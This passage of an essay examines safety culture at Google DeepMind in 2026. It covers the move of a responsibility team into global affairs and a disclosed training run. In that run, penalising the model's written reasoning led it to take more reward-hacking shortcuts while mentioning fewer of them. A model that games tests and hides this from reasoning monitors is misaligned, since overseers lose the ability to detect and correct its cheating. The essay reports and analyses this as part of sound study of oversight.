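A reorganisation in 2026 gave safety staff a different reason for concern. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported on 28 August that in early September Google would move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy.

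The team's technical work matters a great deal for safety. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups instead. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relays the same worries, along with a fear that the team would get worse at detecting threats.

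Google's earlier reasoning gives some support to the worry about access. When Google moved Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind in 2024, *Building for our AI future* explained that the company wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If being close to the developers helped the teams, moving one of them away in 2026 presumably makes its work harder.

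There are also reasonable arguments for the move. Safety experts often prefer testers who don't report to the people racing to finish a product, and a team outside DeepMind is less bound by the Gemini teams' deadlines. A central team can also apply one standard across the company and give regulators consistent answers. In 2024 Google moved some other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group, and said that its changes as a whole created "clearer responsibility and accountability". Google could defend the 2026 move on similar grounds.

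That case would be stronger if the team had gone to an independent safety office. Global affairs exists partly to protect Google's position with governments and the public, so it has reason to dislike an alarming test result. Its president, Kent Walker, had defended the Pentagon contract to staff in April. A tester who found that Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon would now work in the organisation that has to manage the political consequences, though this doesn't imply that anyone would bury the result.

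However, the episode is weak evidence of fear, because the staff did object. They told managers that the change could damage safety work, and no report has emerged that Google punished them for it. They apparently lacked influence, as did Turner and the petitioners.

### The training error that Google published

In October Google disclosed a technical mistake that it could easily have kept quiet. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work on the new model, and the accompanying report described the mistake, which occurred in a separate, smaller training run.

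Researchers check a model's written reasoning for cheating, among other things. A model might exploit a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In the training run that Google described, a penalty meant to discourage such shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning too. Training therefore rewarded the model for not mentioning shortcuts, whether or not it took them.

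According to the results Cheng quotes, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

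A rough calculation shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applies to shortcuts themselves. It would have mentioned about 89 of those 100 in its reasoning. By the end, it would have taken 126 and mentioned about 80. A researcher who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement, even though the hidden ones had quadrupled from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged Edmondson's nursing units by their recorded errors would have faced the same problem.

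The disclosure is some evidence that DeepMind's staff can speak about technical dangers. Someone analysed the failed run, others took the analysis seriously, and Google published figures that competitors and critics could use against it. A laboratory that routinely suppressed bad technical news probably wouldn't have published them.

This was a fairly easy admission for Google to make, though. The run did not contribute to any production model, so Google did not have to withdraw or delay anything. The result also supports the company's existing practice of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, so Google had to publish some safety information, though probably not this. And the people who look for such errors are doing their jobs, while an engineer on a product team who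 finds a serious flaw two days before a launch is in a much more awkward position.

The disclosure is better evidence about technical reporting than the complaints about the contract clause are, because it shows the company handling a technical fault. It makes a general silence about safety at DeepMind unlikely, but it can't rule out silence about faults that would be expensive to fix or that involve a military customer.

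### What Google may decide for itself

A company is entitled to sign a lawful contract that some of its employees dislike. Google's directors answer to shareholders and the courts, and an elected government decides what its armed forces need. The staff who objected had not been chosen to represent their colleagues, many of whom may have agreed with the contract. Reason's account of a just culture doesn't give engineers a veto over customers. It isn't a safety failure when employees argue against a contract and lose, though they may have good moral reasons to resign.

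Treating every objection to a military contract as a safety report could make the laboratory less safe. Investigators would have to find the warnings about faulty models among hundreds of political disagreements. Managers might also start to suspect that technical warnings were really political objections, and take them less seriously.

Turner draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same events: society can't rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm. He wants legislation, binding contracts, independent auditors, and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve. Andreas Kirsch also wants formal oversight. Their proposals would protect the public even if staff stayed silent, so the case for them doesn't require evidence that fear has damaged technical safety. But it assumes a moral view about which lawful uses a company should refuse, and Google's leaders can reasonably dispute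 that view.

Executives' right to decide is a weaker defence of their decisions when fear has kept staff from telling them what they know. If executives knew that Gemini confused ambulances with trucks and sold it for a targeting system anyway, others could judge that choice. But they would make the same sale without knowing the risk if the engineer who found the fault stayed quiet because she thought her manager would call her report activism.
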